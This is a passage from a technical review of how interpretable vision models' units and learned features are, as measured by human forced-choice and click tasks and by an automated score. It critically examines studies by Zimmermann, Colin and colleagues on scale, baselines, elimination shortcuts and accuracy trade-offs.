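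Zimmermann and colleagues' results are good evidence that scores did not rise with scale, but much weaker evidence that they fell. Most of the differences between pairs of models are not statistically significant, and they report in the paper that they found no practically relevant differences. On their project page, they write that GoogLeNet is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art models, which is a stronger claim than their statistics support.

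Zimmermann and colleagues planned their study around a difference of 10 percentage points, which they considered practically relevant. Scores in their pilot had a standard deviation of 15 points. With that spread and 84 units per model, each model's average is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, and the difference between two models by about 4.5. The study could therefore rule out a large improvement, but a difference of 3 points between two models would be hard to distinguish from chance variation in which units were sampled.

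The range of sizes was also modest. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, but the largest vision model at the time had 22 billion, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B. The researchers could not include that model because its weights were not public. Given the trend among the nine models they tested, they thought a larger one was unlikely to change the result.

No comparison in the study isolates scale completely. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in size, but also in almost everything else. The comparison between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 comes closest, because WideResNet-50 has the same basic design with wider layers. The CLIP models were trained on far more images than their counterparts, but also on a different task, matching images with captions. If more data made units clearer and the different task made them less clear, the two effects could cancel out.

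Some evidence suggests that the averages hide opposing changes in early and late layers. In the CLIP ViT, later layers scored clearly higher than earlier ones, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between a layer's position and its score. The correlation was 0.39 in the CLIP ResNet and between −0.16 and 0.28 in the other seven models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. They conclude that training on very large data sets may make later layers easier to understand at the expense of early ones. If so, a researcher who tested only late layers might find that more training data helps interpretability.

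Units within one model differed far more in how easy they were to understand than the models did on average. The researchers tested two possible explanations. A unit might be easier to understand if its activation is concentrated in one part of the picture, since people can then see what it responds to. It might also be easier to understand if it is rarely active, since it may then respond to something specific. Neither property predicted a unit's score to any useful degree.

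### Why adversarial training helped with synthetic images

One model did stand out when the reference images were synthetic. Robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, and higher than every other model in this part of the study except GoogLeNet. (The part left out the two vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them.)

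The robust model's lead with synthetic images probably doesn't mean that adversarial training makes units more interpretable, since it had no such lead with natural images. Natural images also remained much more helpful than synthetic ones for every model. The lead more likely comes from how the synthetic images are made. In an ordinary network, a program that adjusts pixels to excite a unit can often succeed with faint, noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person. A robust network responds less to such patterns, so the program has to produce something more recognisable. Synthetic images would then favour the robust model even if its units were no clearer, much as the logit lens favoured GPT-2.

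GoogLeNet's good result with synthetic images may also be partly due to the method, which researchers had developed and tuned mainly on this network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings suited to GoogLeNet worked poorly on other networks, so they had a program search for suitable settings for each unit. This makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot undo every earlier choice that favoured GoogLeNet.

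### Less extreme images

The test covers only a tiny part of each unit's behaviour, so a score of 80% does not show that people understood most of what these units do. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues took the 180 most exciting images as possible reference images and the next 20 as queries. The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, so all the exciting images in the test come from the top 0.02%.

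They repeated the test for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme queries and the same reference images. In the mildest version, the exciting query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so it excited the unit more than 99% of images did but less than roughly 12,800 others. Scores still dropped sharply, and they fell further when the queries came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic reference images, less extreme queries brought performance close to chance. People's scores on a unit in the easy version poorly predicted how far its score would fall.

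Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder versions are unfair. They could be if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and something else at slightly lower ones, because the reference images would show the first and the query might show the second. They looked at the distribution of activations for 15 GoogLeNet units, and each had a single smooth peak, with no separate bumps at the upper end. They took this as a sign that the easier and harder queries reflect the same kind of behaviour.

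This check is weaker than it looks, because the distribution can be perfectly smooth even when the top images show only part of what a neuron responds to. For example, if the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars responds slightly more strongly to cats on average, its very top images will be mostly cats and those a little lower will be a mixture. A person who has seen only cats would then fail on a car. That failure is informative, because the person has misunderstood the neuron. The harder test may be unfair to the participants, but it measures their understanding of the neuron more accurately.

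The main limitation for comparing models is that the harder test covered only two of the nine, and these two share an architecture. Nobody knows whether scores would drop as much for the other seven. Models that look alike at the extremes could differ a good deal on the images they mostly process.

### Solving the test by elimination

Some participants in the original experiment described a shortcut to Borowski and colleagues. If they could easily tell which query was the non-exciting one, they could simply choose the other, without knowing what the unit responds to.

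*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen. Suppose a unit responds to fish scales. Its exciting images will all show fish, while the non-exciting ones may all show dogs. A participant can then sort the two queries into fish and dogs and be right every time without noticing the scales.

They first repeated the neuron test on ResNet-50 and obtained 78.8%, compared with the 83.0% they read off a chart in the nine-model study. They rightly regard this as a successful replication, given that they recruited different people and used slightly different units. But the 4.2-point difference between the two ResNet-50 scores is larger than many of the differences between networks.

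In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues tried to block the shortcut. For each set of exciting images, they looked up the ImageNet categories and searched the 400 least exciting images for nine from the same categories. Where this failed, they accepted broader categories. In the fish example, both sides of the screen would now show fish, and only the scales would differ. The score for neurons was 76.2%, slightly lower than before. After looking through the trials, they judged the control only partly successful, so the shortcut may still explain part of this score.

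A later control measured the shortcut instead of trying to remove it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues changed the trials for two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the exciting reference images with images from the middle of the ranking (position 25,000 of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit. The non-exciting images and the two queries stayed the same. If the test measured only what people learned about the unit from the exciting images, they should now have scored 50%.

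Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials; 95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials; 95% confidence interval 51.3–55.9%). Both scores are significantly above chance. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the shortcut seems to work better on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32.

Elimination is the most likely explanation. In the original experiment, people without reference images were close to chance, which suggests that the queries alone are not enough. The only other useful information in the control is the set of non-exciting images. In one trial that Colin and colleagues print, these images make it easy to see that the unit is not a corn detector, but hard to say what it does detect.

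Knowing what a unit does not respond to is very little knowledge about the unit. Ruling out corn, for example, leaves almost everything else. In many convolutional networks, the next step also replaces all negative activations with zero. The rest of the network then receives the same value whether an image suppresses the unit strongly or barely, so a person who has learned what suppresses the unit has learned something the network does not use.

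A different task might make elimination harder. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two altered images, for instance with a region covered up, would excite a unit more. If both are versions of the same photograph, participants can't choose by telling a fish from a dog, and have to know which part of the picture matters. The nine-model study did not use this task.

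### Correcting for the baseline

If people can score 60% on one model and 53.6% on another while knowing almost nothing about what excites their units, raw scores are not comparable. The obvious remedy is to correct each score for its own baseline. Colin and colleagues do this by subtraction, and the order of the two models reverses. ResNet-50 is ahead by 83% to 80% before the correction, but it is only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. (They print 27 points, but 80 − 53.6 is 26.4.)

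The usual correction for guessing, which is also reasonable, subtracts the baseline and then divides by the difference between a perfect score and the baseline. This correction puts ResNet-50 ahead again, but Colin and colleagues do not calculate it.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Baseline | 60.0% | 53.6% | |
| Score minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | ViT-B/32 |
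| Share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% | ResNet-50 |

The two corrections measure different things. Subtraction measures how many more answers people get right because of the exciting images. This puts a model with a high baseline at a disadvantage because it has less room to gain. ResNet-50 can gain at most 40 points, while ViT-B/32 can gain up to 46.4.

Division follows from a simple model of what participants do. Suppose a person understands a unit with probability *u* and then always answers correctly. Otherwise they fall back on elimination and guessing, which succeed with probability *b*, the baseline. The expected score is

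score = u + (1 − u) · b,

and solving for *u* gives

u = (score − b) / (1 − b).

Under this model, the fraction of units people understand is (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 ≈ 0.569 for ViT-B/32. Both are a little over half, which is much less impressive than 80%.

Division is the better choice if the question is how many units people understand, but its assumptions are doubtful too. It assumes that elimination is equally useful on every unit. If elimination works best on the units that people understand anyway, it helps less on the rest, and the formula underestimates *u*. The control may also give too low a baseline, because people may have been misled by looking for a pattern in images that had none. Elimination would then help more in the real test than it did in the control.

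The differences are too small to show which model is more interpretable, and the ranking depends on the choice of correction. The raw scores are rounded to whole percentages, and if the score for ViT-B/32 were 80.4% instead of 80%, it would lead under division as well, by 57.8% to 57.5%. Its 3.4-point lead under subtraction is also uncertain. In 2024, Colin and colleagues put the uncertainty of ResNet-50's raw score at ±2 points. If the raw score of ViT-B/32 is equally uncertain, the lead has a margin of error of about 4 points.

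The control also affects how to read the main result of the nine-model study, because equal raw scores can hide a sizeable difference in interpretability. If two models both score 80%, but one has a baseline of 50% and the other a baseline of 60%, the formula gives 60% of units understood for the first and 50% for the second. Nobody has measured the baselines of seven of the nine models, so the raw scores could be hiding a moderate benefit or a moderate cost of scale. The finding that no model came close to a perfect score, even on the easiest version of the test, remains well supported.

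Better baselines would not solve the problem that features need not correspond to single neurons. Testing more units is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, so they released their data to help others automate the test. Colin and colleagues also used human participants, but did not test single neurons or ask participants to choose between two images.

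## Testing people on learned features

The test with two query images also works for learned features. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues used it on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. They found that the choice between neurons and learned features affects which network people seem to understand better.

They started with 80 neurons in each network and built a partner for each one. For a given neuron, they took the 300 images that excite it most and recorded the activations of its whole layer on these images in a matrix A. They then approximated A by a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

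A ≈ Z · Dᵀ

The ten columns of D are directions in the layer, and Z holds the strength of each direction in each data point. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, serves much the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder. Colin and colleagues preferred it because the activations they studied are never negative, and a sparse autoencoder can learn directions that could not occur in such a layer. The neuron's partner was the direction that was strongest in more of the 300 images than any other. If the neuron is polysemantic, the partner should respond to only one of the neuron's features.

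They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392. The second and third experiments used the control that matches image categories.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, with control | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, with control | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

People did significantly better with dictionary directions than with neurons in all three experiments. They did about equally well on the two networks' neurons, but scored 3.6 points higher on ResNet50's dictionary directions than on the other network's.

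Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition. For each direction *d* in a layer of *p* neurons, they computed

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the vector. H is 1 for a direction that lies along a single neuron and 0 for one that involves all neurons equally. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. ResNet50 thus seems to spread its features over more neurons, so a test of single neurons would understate how well people can understand it.

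There is fairly good evidence that the units matter, but weaker evidence that ResNet50 is the more interpretable network. If dictionary directions vary as much as neurons did in the pilot of the nine-model study, a difference between two samples of 80 is uncertain by about 4.6 points, which is more than ResNet50's lead. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that ten directions fitted to the images that most activate one neuron are very different from a dictionary for a whole layer.

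### Comparable features from six models

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the study that measured the elimination shortcut, does use dictionaries for whole layers. Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised models, trained to classify labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The four foundation models have the same basic size as ViT-B, while ViT-S is smaller.

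For each model, they trained a TopK autoencoder on the last layer, with 38 dictionary entries active per image patch. The dictionary had ten times as many entries as the layer has dimensions, which gave 3,840 learned features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other models.

Colin and colleagues then used a shared set of images to choose which features to test, because a random sample might have shown people animal features from one model and background features from another. The 1,000 ImageNet categories fall into 559 broader classes, and they drew one image from each class. They also trained a linear classifier on top of each model. For each image, they selected the three features from each model that contributed most to its classifier's prediction, leaving out any that were active on more than 10% of patches. If the image shows a mud turtle, people are tested on the features that each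 model uses to recognise a mud turtle.

This produced 1,677 image-feature pairs per model. Because one feature can matter for several images, there were fewer different features than pairs, from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

The method makes the features comparable in function, but it may also favour the supervised models. It selects features that help to classify ImageNet photographs, and those two models were trained to classify images. A feature that CLIP uses only for, say, styles of painting would rarely enter the test.

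### Where a feature is active

Participants saw one synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly excited the feature, plus a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active. They saw no images that failed to excite it, so they could not succeed by elimination.

In the first task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. Colin and colleagues compared each click with a heatmap of the photograph, and they call the result localizability. They made the heatmap with RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

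Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

The hottest pixel scores 1, and a pixel with the average value scores 0.5. Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of pixels are below the average. A click on a pixel hotter than 90% of the image then scores 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.1/0.2) = 0.75.

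Random clicking does not generally score 0.5, although Colin and colleagues describe that score as chance. If a share *m* of the pixels is below the average value, random clicks on those pixels have a mean score of 0.25, and clicks on the rest have a mean score of 0.75. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.5 if half the pixels are below the average but 0.35 in the example above. In the first version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that random clicks average 0.5 for every feature. The current version drops this sentence and gives 0.5 only as the score for a click at the average value.

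This error probably does not explain the results, because it puts features with small active areas at a disadvantage, and these scored best. A more serious problem is that many people who don't understand a feature will click on the main object rather than at random, even though the instructions warned them that the feature might be elsewhere. This strategy works better for models whose features usually lie on the main object. Colin and colleagues measured what people score without useful information in the two-image test, but report no such control for the click task.

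### What a feature represents

In the second task, participants gave a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The task measures what Colin and colleagues call semanticity, which they score in two ways.

Plausibility measures whether the description fits the images. The score is the average cosine similarity between the description and a crop from each of the nine photographs, taken around the spot where the feature is most active. A version of CLIP, which places text and images in the same space, makes the comparison. A description paired with images for a different feature scores about 0.19, and actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.

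Agreement measures whether different people describe the same feature in similar ways. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between these vectors. This requires several descriptions per feature, so the task covered only about 300 features per model.

People can agree on a feature's label even when the label is wrong. For example, three people might all write "dog" for a feature that responds to grass.

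### The scores

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks. The table gives the median for each model. Its third column shows the results when Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

| Model | Localizability | Localizability with HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
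| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised model of the same size. The supervised model, ViT-B, beat all four foundation models on every measure except confidence, where DINOv2 came first. But the size of ViT-B's lead on localizability depends on the method used to make the heatmaps. It was 6.3 points ahead of the best foundation model with RISE and only 1.4 points ahead with HSIC. Switching from RISE to HSIC also moved ViT-S from second place to fourth.

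The descriptions provide firmer evidence. The program that scored plausibility is a version of CLIP, one of the models under test, which could have biased the results. But when Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other programs, both supervised models scored higher than all four foundation models each time, and SigLIP came last.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether dictionary quality could explain the results. The dictionaries for ViT-S and ViT-B reconstruct activations almost equally well, with an explained variance of about 0.71 for each, yet the models differ by 5.7 points in localizability. When they retrained each dictionary and kept only the features that reappeared, no model's score changed by more than 3.3 points, and the supervised models stayed ahead.

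That check used the same kind of autoencoder throughout. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT with three kinds of autoencoder on three image collections. To produce the score, a language model describes a feature from captions of image patches, then predicts the feature's activation on other patches. The ViT came last in six of the nine combinations of autoencoder and collection, including all three with TopK autoencoders. With another kind of autoencoder, SigLIP came last on all three collections. A second measure, based on image similarity, put the ViT first in all nine combinations. These results give reason to doubt that the order of the models would hold for every reasonable choice of dictionary and measure. They don't refute the human study, because the language model receives no images and most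 of its scores with TopK autoencoders were close to zero.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. The position paper *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that whether people can understand a model has to be measured rather than inferred. The DINOv2 result suggests that asking people whether they understand is not an adequate measurement.

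### Local features and broad categories

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that go with higher scores, and found two.

The first is locality, the degree to which a feature is active in a small part of the image. They measured it by applying the formula for H to heatmaps, with pixels in place of neurons. Its correlation with the models' scores was 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. The proposed explanation is that people know what to look at when a feature is active only on a turtle's shell, but have to guess what the active regions have in common when they cover half the picture.

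Part of the correlation with plausibility could come from the scoring, because a crop around the most active spot shows all of a small feature but only part of a spread-out one. Cropping cannot explain all of it, since the supervised models also led when the program compared descriptions with full images.

The second property is agreement with people's broad categories. In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and choose the one least like the others. The images may come from very different categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, or differ only in fine detail. On THINGS, a data set of the first kind, a model's agreement with people correlated at 0.84 with its localizability score and at 0.85 with both its plausibility and agreement scores. On a second data set of this kind, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement with people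 on fine detail did not predict the scores.

DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, with practically the same ImageNet accuracy. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that training for locality can close part of the gap without making a model less capable. However, DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in its training data and details of its architecture, and its plausibility score was only 0.001 higher.

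An experiment that changes one model is more informative. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) gave 119 people the click task, using DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 trained further on human similarity judgments. The extra training raised DINOv2's localizability from 71.2 to 86.8, about the level of ViT-B, and made its features visibly more local.

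This supports locality as an explanation, but it fits less well with the claim about broad categories, because the extra training used judgments about fine detail. Agreement on fine detail may have no effect of its own, and training for it may help only when it also makes features more local. The same experiment also weakens the case for DINOv3. DINOv3's median was 6.9 points above the original DINOv2's, but the difference was not significant in an analysis that allowed for variation among participants and images.

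### Is interpretability unrelated to capability?

Colin and colleagues also compared the scores with performance on three tasks and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent. None of the nine correlations is statistically significant.

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing a scene into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
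| Telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A lack of significance therefore says little. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.48 runs from −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relation or a moderate benefit. For −0.77, the interval runs from −0.97 to 0.11. All six correlations for the first two tasks are negative, and if anything this hints at a trade-off. (They are not six separate pieces of evidence, since they come from the same six models and the three measures tend to move together.)

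The experiment with human similarity judgments supports the same conclusion. The training that made DINOv2 much easier to understand also lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 84% to 77%.

The study does support the more modest claim that equally capable models can differ in interpretability. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are one example, if the difference between them is real. The type of training does not always matter much for localizability either. CLIP and ViT-S are trained differently, but both reach 78.2% on ImageNet and their localizability scores are within a point of each other.

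The small number of models also limits conclusions about locality and broad categories. Colin and colleagues report 33 correlations between interpretability and some property of the models, and seven are significant. If the tests were independent, we would expect one or two by chance, so seven is more than chance would easily produce. But six of the seven concern locality or the THINGS data set, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that these two properties may vary together. If they do, six models are too few to tell which one matters.

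The type of correlation also matters. The paper describes its figures as rank correlations, which use only the order of the models. But *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter paper on the click task by Colin, Oliver and Serre, lists the models' scores, and the 0.84 for THINGS and localizability matches only their ordinary correlation. The rank correlation is 0.77, below the significance threshold of 0.89 for six models. The link with broad categories is therefore a plausible hypothesis that needs testing on more models.

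### Size and depth

ViT-S and ViT-B are the only pair that differs mainly in size. The larger model scored 5.7 points higher on localizability and slightly higher on agreement, and plausibility differed by no more than 0.001. This is weak evidence in favor of larger models, since it comes from a single pair and ViT-B also had a dictionary twice as large. As with the Pythia models, the larger dictionary could explain some of the difference by producing more specific features.

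The gap between ViT-B and the foundation models is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because those models differ from ViT-B in training task as well as training data. The gap appears both with learning from images alone and with learning from captions, so Colin and colleagues argue that neither can be the cause. That doesn't follow, because each could lower interpretability in its own way. Colin and colleagues also note that the gap might shrink or reverse in larger models.

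All of these results concern the last layer. In a supervised model, this layer feeds directly into the choice of a category, so its features may be unusually close to things people have names for. In a foundation model, the last layer has to serve many other uses. A foundation model could have equally clear features a few layers earlier, and this study would have missed them. Depth can matter, since in the older experiment with ResNet50 and VGG16, people did better on dictionary directions from later layers, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between depth and score. Testing every layer of six models would take many thousands more human responses.

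## Scoring vision models by program

Replacing human participants with a program makes it affordable to test every layer. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the forced-choice test for single neurons and channels. Their program's output, the Machine Interpretability Score, estimates how often people would choose the right image. On average, scoring a whole model takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers scored 835 models and estimated that testing them with people would have cost more than a billion dollars.

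### From image similarity to a score

The program relies on DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images are. DreamSim combines several vision models, which its developers trained further to match people's similarity judgments. For each of the two query images, the program computes the average similarity to the nine exciting reference images, E⁺, and to the nine non-exciting ones, E⁻. Call this average s(q, E). If q⁺ is the query that excites the unit and q⁻ is the other one, then

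Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻),

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻),

and the probability of a right choice is

p = σ(α · (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The Machine Interpretability Score is the mean of p over 20 trials with different images.

The constant α controls how quickly p rises with the difference in similarity. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to the human scores of about 38 units, 5% of those in the earlier nine-model study, and report a value of 0.16. The formula as printed can't produce the survey's scores with this value. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ can't exceed 4 and p can't exceed σ(0.64), or about 0.65. Yet every model in the survey averages about 0.80 or more. The scores make sense if the program divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying, so the following example divides.

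| | Similarity to exciting images | Similarity to non-exciting images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting query | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Non-exciting query | 0.28 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

The two differences are 0.35 apart. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 2.19, and σ(2.19) is about 0.90, so the program would predict that people get this trial right 90% of the time. It never produces a description of what the unit responds to.

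### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the program's scores with the human scores from the nine-model study. The correlation between model averages was 0.98, and the rank correlation was 0.94. These figures probably include scores from the harder versions of the test that people took on two of the models. Those scores are much lower, which widens the range and makes a high correlation easier to reach. Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, also reproduced the model averages well but were clearly worse at predicting scores for single units.

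The correlation over single units is therefore a stricter test. It was 0.80 with DreamSim, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.50 with LPIPS. Each human score comes from only about 30 responses, so it contains considerable random noise. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that this noise limits the achievable correlation to about 0.82, which leaves almost no room for improvement on these data.

They also used the program to make predictions about units that nobody had tested. They picked the 42 units with the highest predicted scores and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The predicted scores averaged 0.99 for the easy units in both models, and 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50 for the hard ones. Then 236 people took the test. They scored highest on the easy units, lower on randomly chosen units and lowest on the hard ones, and their scores were close to the predicted values. This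 is the most convincing part of the validation because the predictions were made before people were tested. However, it covers only two convolutional networks, and nobody has tested people on many of the other designs in the survey.

### Elimination is part of the formula

People can partly solve the forced-choice test by ruling out the non-exciting query, and Colin and colleagues found that this works better on some models than on others. The program has the same shortcut. Rearranging its formula shows where it enters:

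Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)].

The first bracket uses only the exciting reference images, and the second uses only the non-exciting ones. In the example above, they contribute 0.22 and 0.13. If someone replaced the exciting images with uninformative ones, the first bracket would be close to zero, but the second alone would still give σ(0.13/0.16), or about 0.69. The program would score well above chance without any information about what excites the unit.

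The formula also gives the same score if the exciting and non-exciting images are swapped. Suppose one unit responds to dogs, and another responds to nothing recognisable but is least active when the image shows a dog. If each unit's exciting images are the other's non-exciting images, both units get the same score, though most people would say they understand only the dog detector.

Fitting α to human answers did not create this problem, and refitting it would not help. A high correlation with human scores does not rule the problem out, because people could use elimination too. Zimmermann and colleagues describe matching a query to the non-exciting images as one of two valid strategies for the task.

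This matters for ranking models because, in Colin and colleagues' control, the baseline for ResNet-50 was 6.4 points above the one for ViT-B/32, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 835 models. The program should make the problem easy to fix. One could drop the second bracket, refit α and rank all the models again, but Zimmermann and colleagues report no such ranking.

### The survey of 835 models

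Nearly all the models came from timm, a public library of image classifiers, and all had at least some training on ImageNet. The survey covers every unit outside each model's first and last layers, except those whose activation never changes, for a total of more than 70 million units. Small differences between models therefore can't be due to random sampling of units, whereas in the nine-model study they could.

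Model averages range only from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scores highest, which supports its reputation among researchers as an unusually understandable network. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the survey with less extreme query images, from the 98th and 2nd percentiles of each unit's activations. GoogLeNet still scored highest among the nine models that people had been tested on, but the order of the others changed somewhat.

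The models' average scores fall in a narrow range, and the best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, but the scores of the worst units vary more. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the scores of all units for 15 models. In the models with the least spread, most units are in a single group with fairly high scores. The five with the most spread have a similar main group and a second group just above 0.5, where people would do little better than guess.

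If the main group averages 0.90 and the second group, which forms the tail, averages 0.55, a model with 29% of its units in the tail averages 0.80. This model is only slightly less interpretable than GoogLeNet on average, but more than a quarter of its units are close to incomprehensible, which would matter more to a safety auditor. Because of such tails, models differ more in their 5th percentile, the score that only the worst 5% of units fall below, than in their average.

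The four models with the greatest spread are GMixer and three versions of ResMLP. These networks alternate between layers that combine the channels at one position in the image and layers that combine positions, without using convolution or attention. Three of the four incomprehensible units that Zimmermann and colleagues show as examples come from layers that combine positions. A unit in such a layer may represent a place in the image, or a mixture of places, rather than a property such as fur or roundness. Part of the tail could therefore come from how the survey divided these layers into units.

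Scoring learned features instead of channels can also raise a model's score. Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of ResNet-50 whose channels averaged 0.854, and the learned features averaged up to 0.922. The gain of almost 7 points is more than half the range across the 835 models. They found no clear benefit on a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912. A ranking based on learned features might therefore look quite different and give GoogLeNet less of an advantage.

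### Accuracy and interpretability

More accurate models tend to score lower. In the final version of the paper, the correlation between the score and ImageNet accuracy is −0.50 in the text and −0.54 in the chart (the rank correlations are −0.55 and −0.59). Either way, accuracy accounts for only 25% to 30% of the variation in scores between models.

This is compatible with Colin and colleagues' human study of six vision transformers, although that study tested learned features instead of neurons. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and how well people could locate a feature was almost the same (−0.48), but it was not significant with so few models.

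The survey also shows that the trade-off is not severe for someone free to choose among models. The table lists some of the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and score.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Machine Interpretability Score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

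Moving from GoogLeNet to this version of ResNet-50 adds 12 percentage points of accuracy and lowers the score by less than one point. The score falls faster near the top of the accuracy range, where the last 2.4 points of accuracy lower it by 2.6 points.

The correlation may arise from the kinds of layer that accurate models contain, rather than from accuracy itself making units harder to understand. Accurate models are often newer, and newer models use different layers. In the survey, the outputs of layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, scored lower than those of batch normalisation, which scored lower than convolutional layers. A model's average can therefore be lower because of its layers. Correlations within single families of models would help to separate the two explanations, but Zimmermann and colleagues do not report them.

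### Deeper and wider layers

Within a model, the score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the layers, rises steadily until the last tenth, and then drops again. Zimmermann and colleagues summarise this by saying that deeper layers are more interpretable, and they report a correlation of 0.85 between depth and score for convolutional and linear layers. They calculated that figure after sorting the layers into 30 groups by depth and averaging each group, which removes most of the variation. Across individual layers, the correlation is 0.38.

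Averaging matters even more for width. Wider layers should score higher if the extra room reduces superposition. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between width and score is 0.94 across five groups but only 0.26 across individual layers, so width accounts for about 7% of the variation in individual layers' scores. It accounts for almost none of the variation for batch normalisation layers.

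The result is weak evidence that designers could make a model more interpretable by widening its layers instead of adding more, though Zimmermann and colleagues take it as a hint of this. They compared wide and narrow layers within the same network, and these also differ in depth and function. Comparing WideResNet-50 with the ordinary ResNet-50 is a better test because the two networks differ mainly in width, and WideResNet-50 ranks lower in the survey.

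### How the score changes during training

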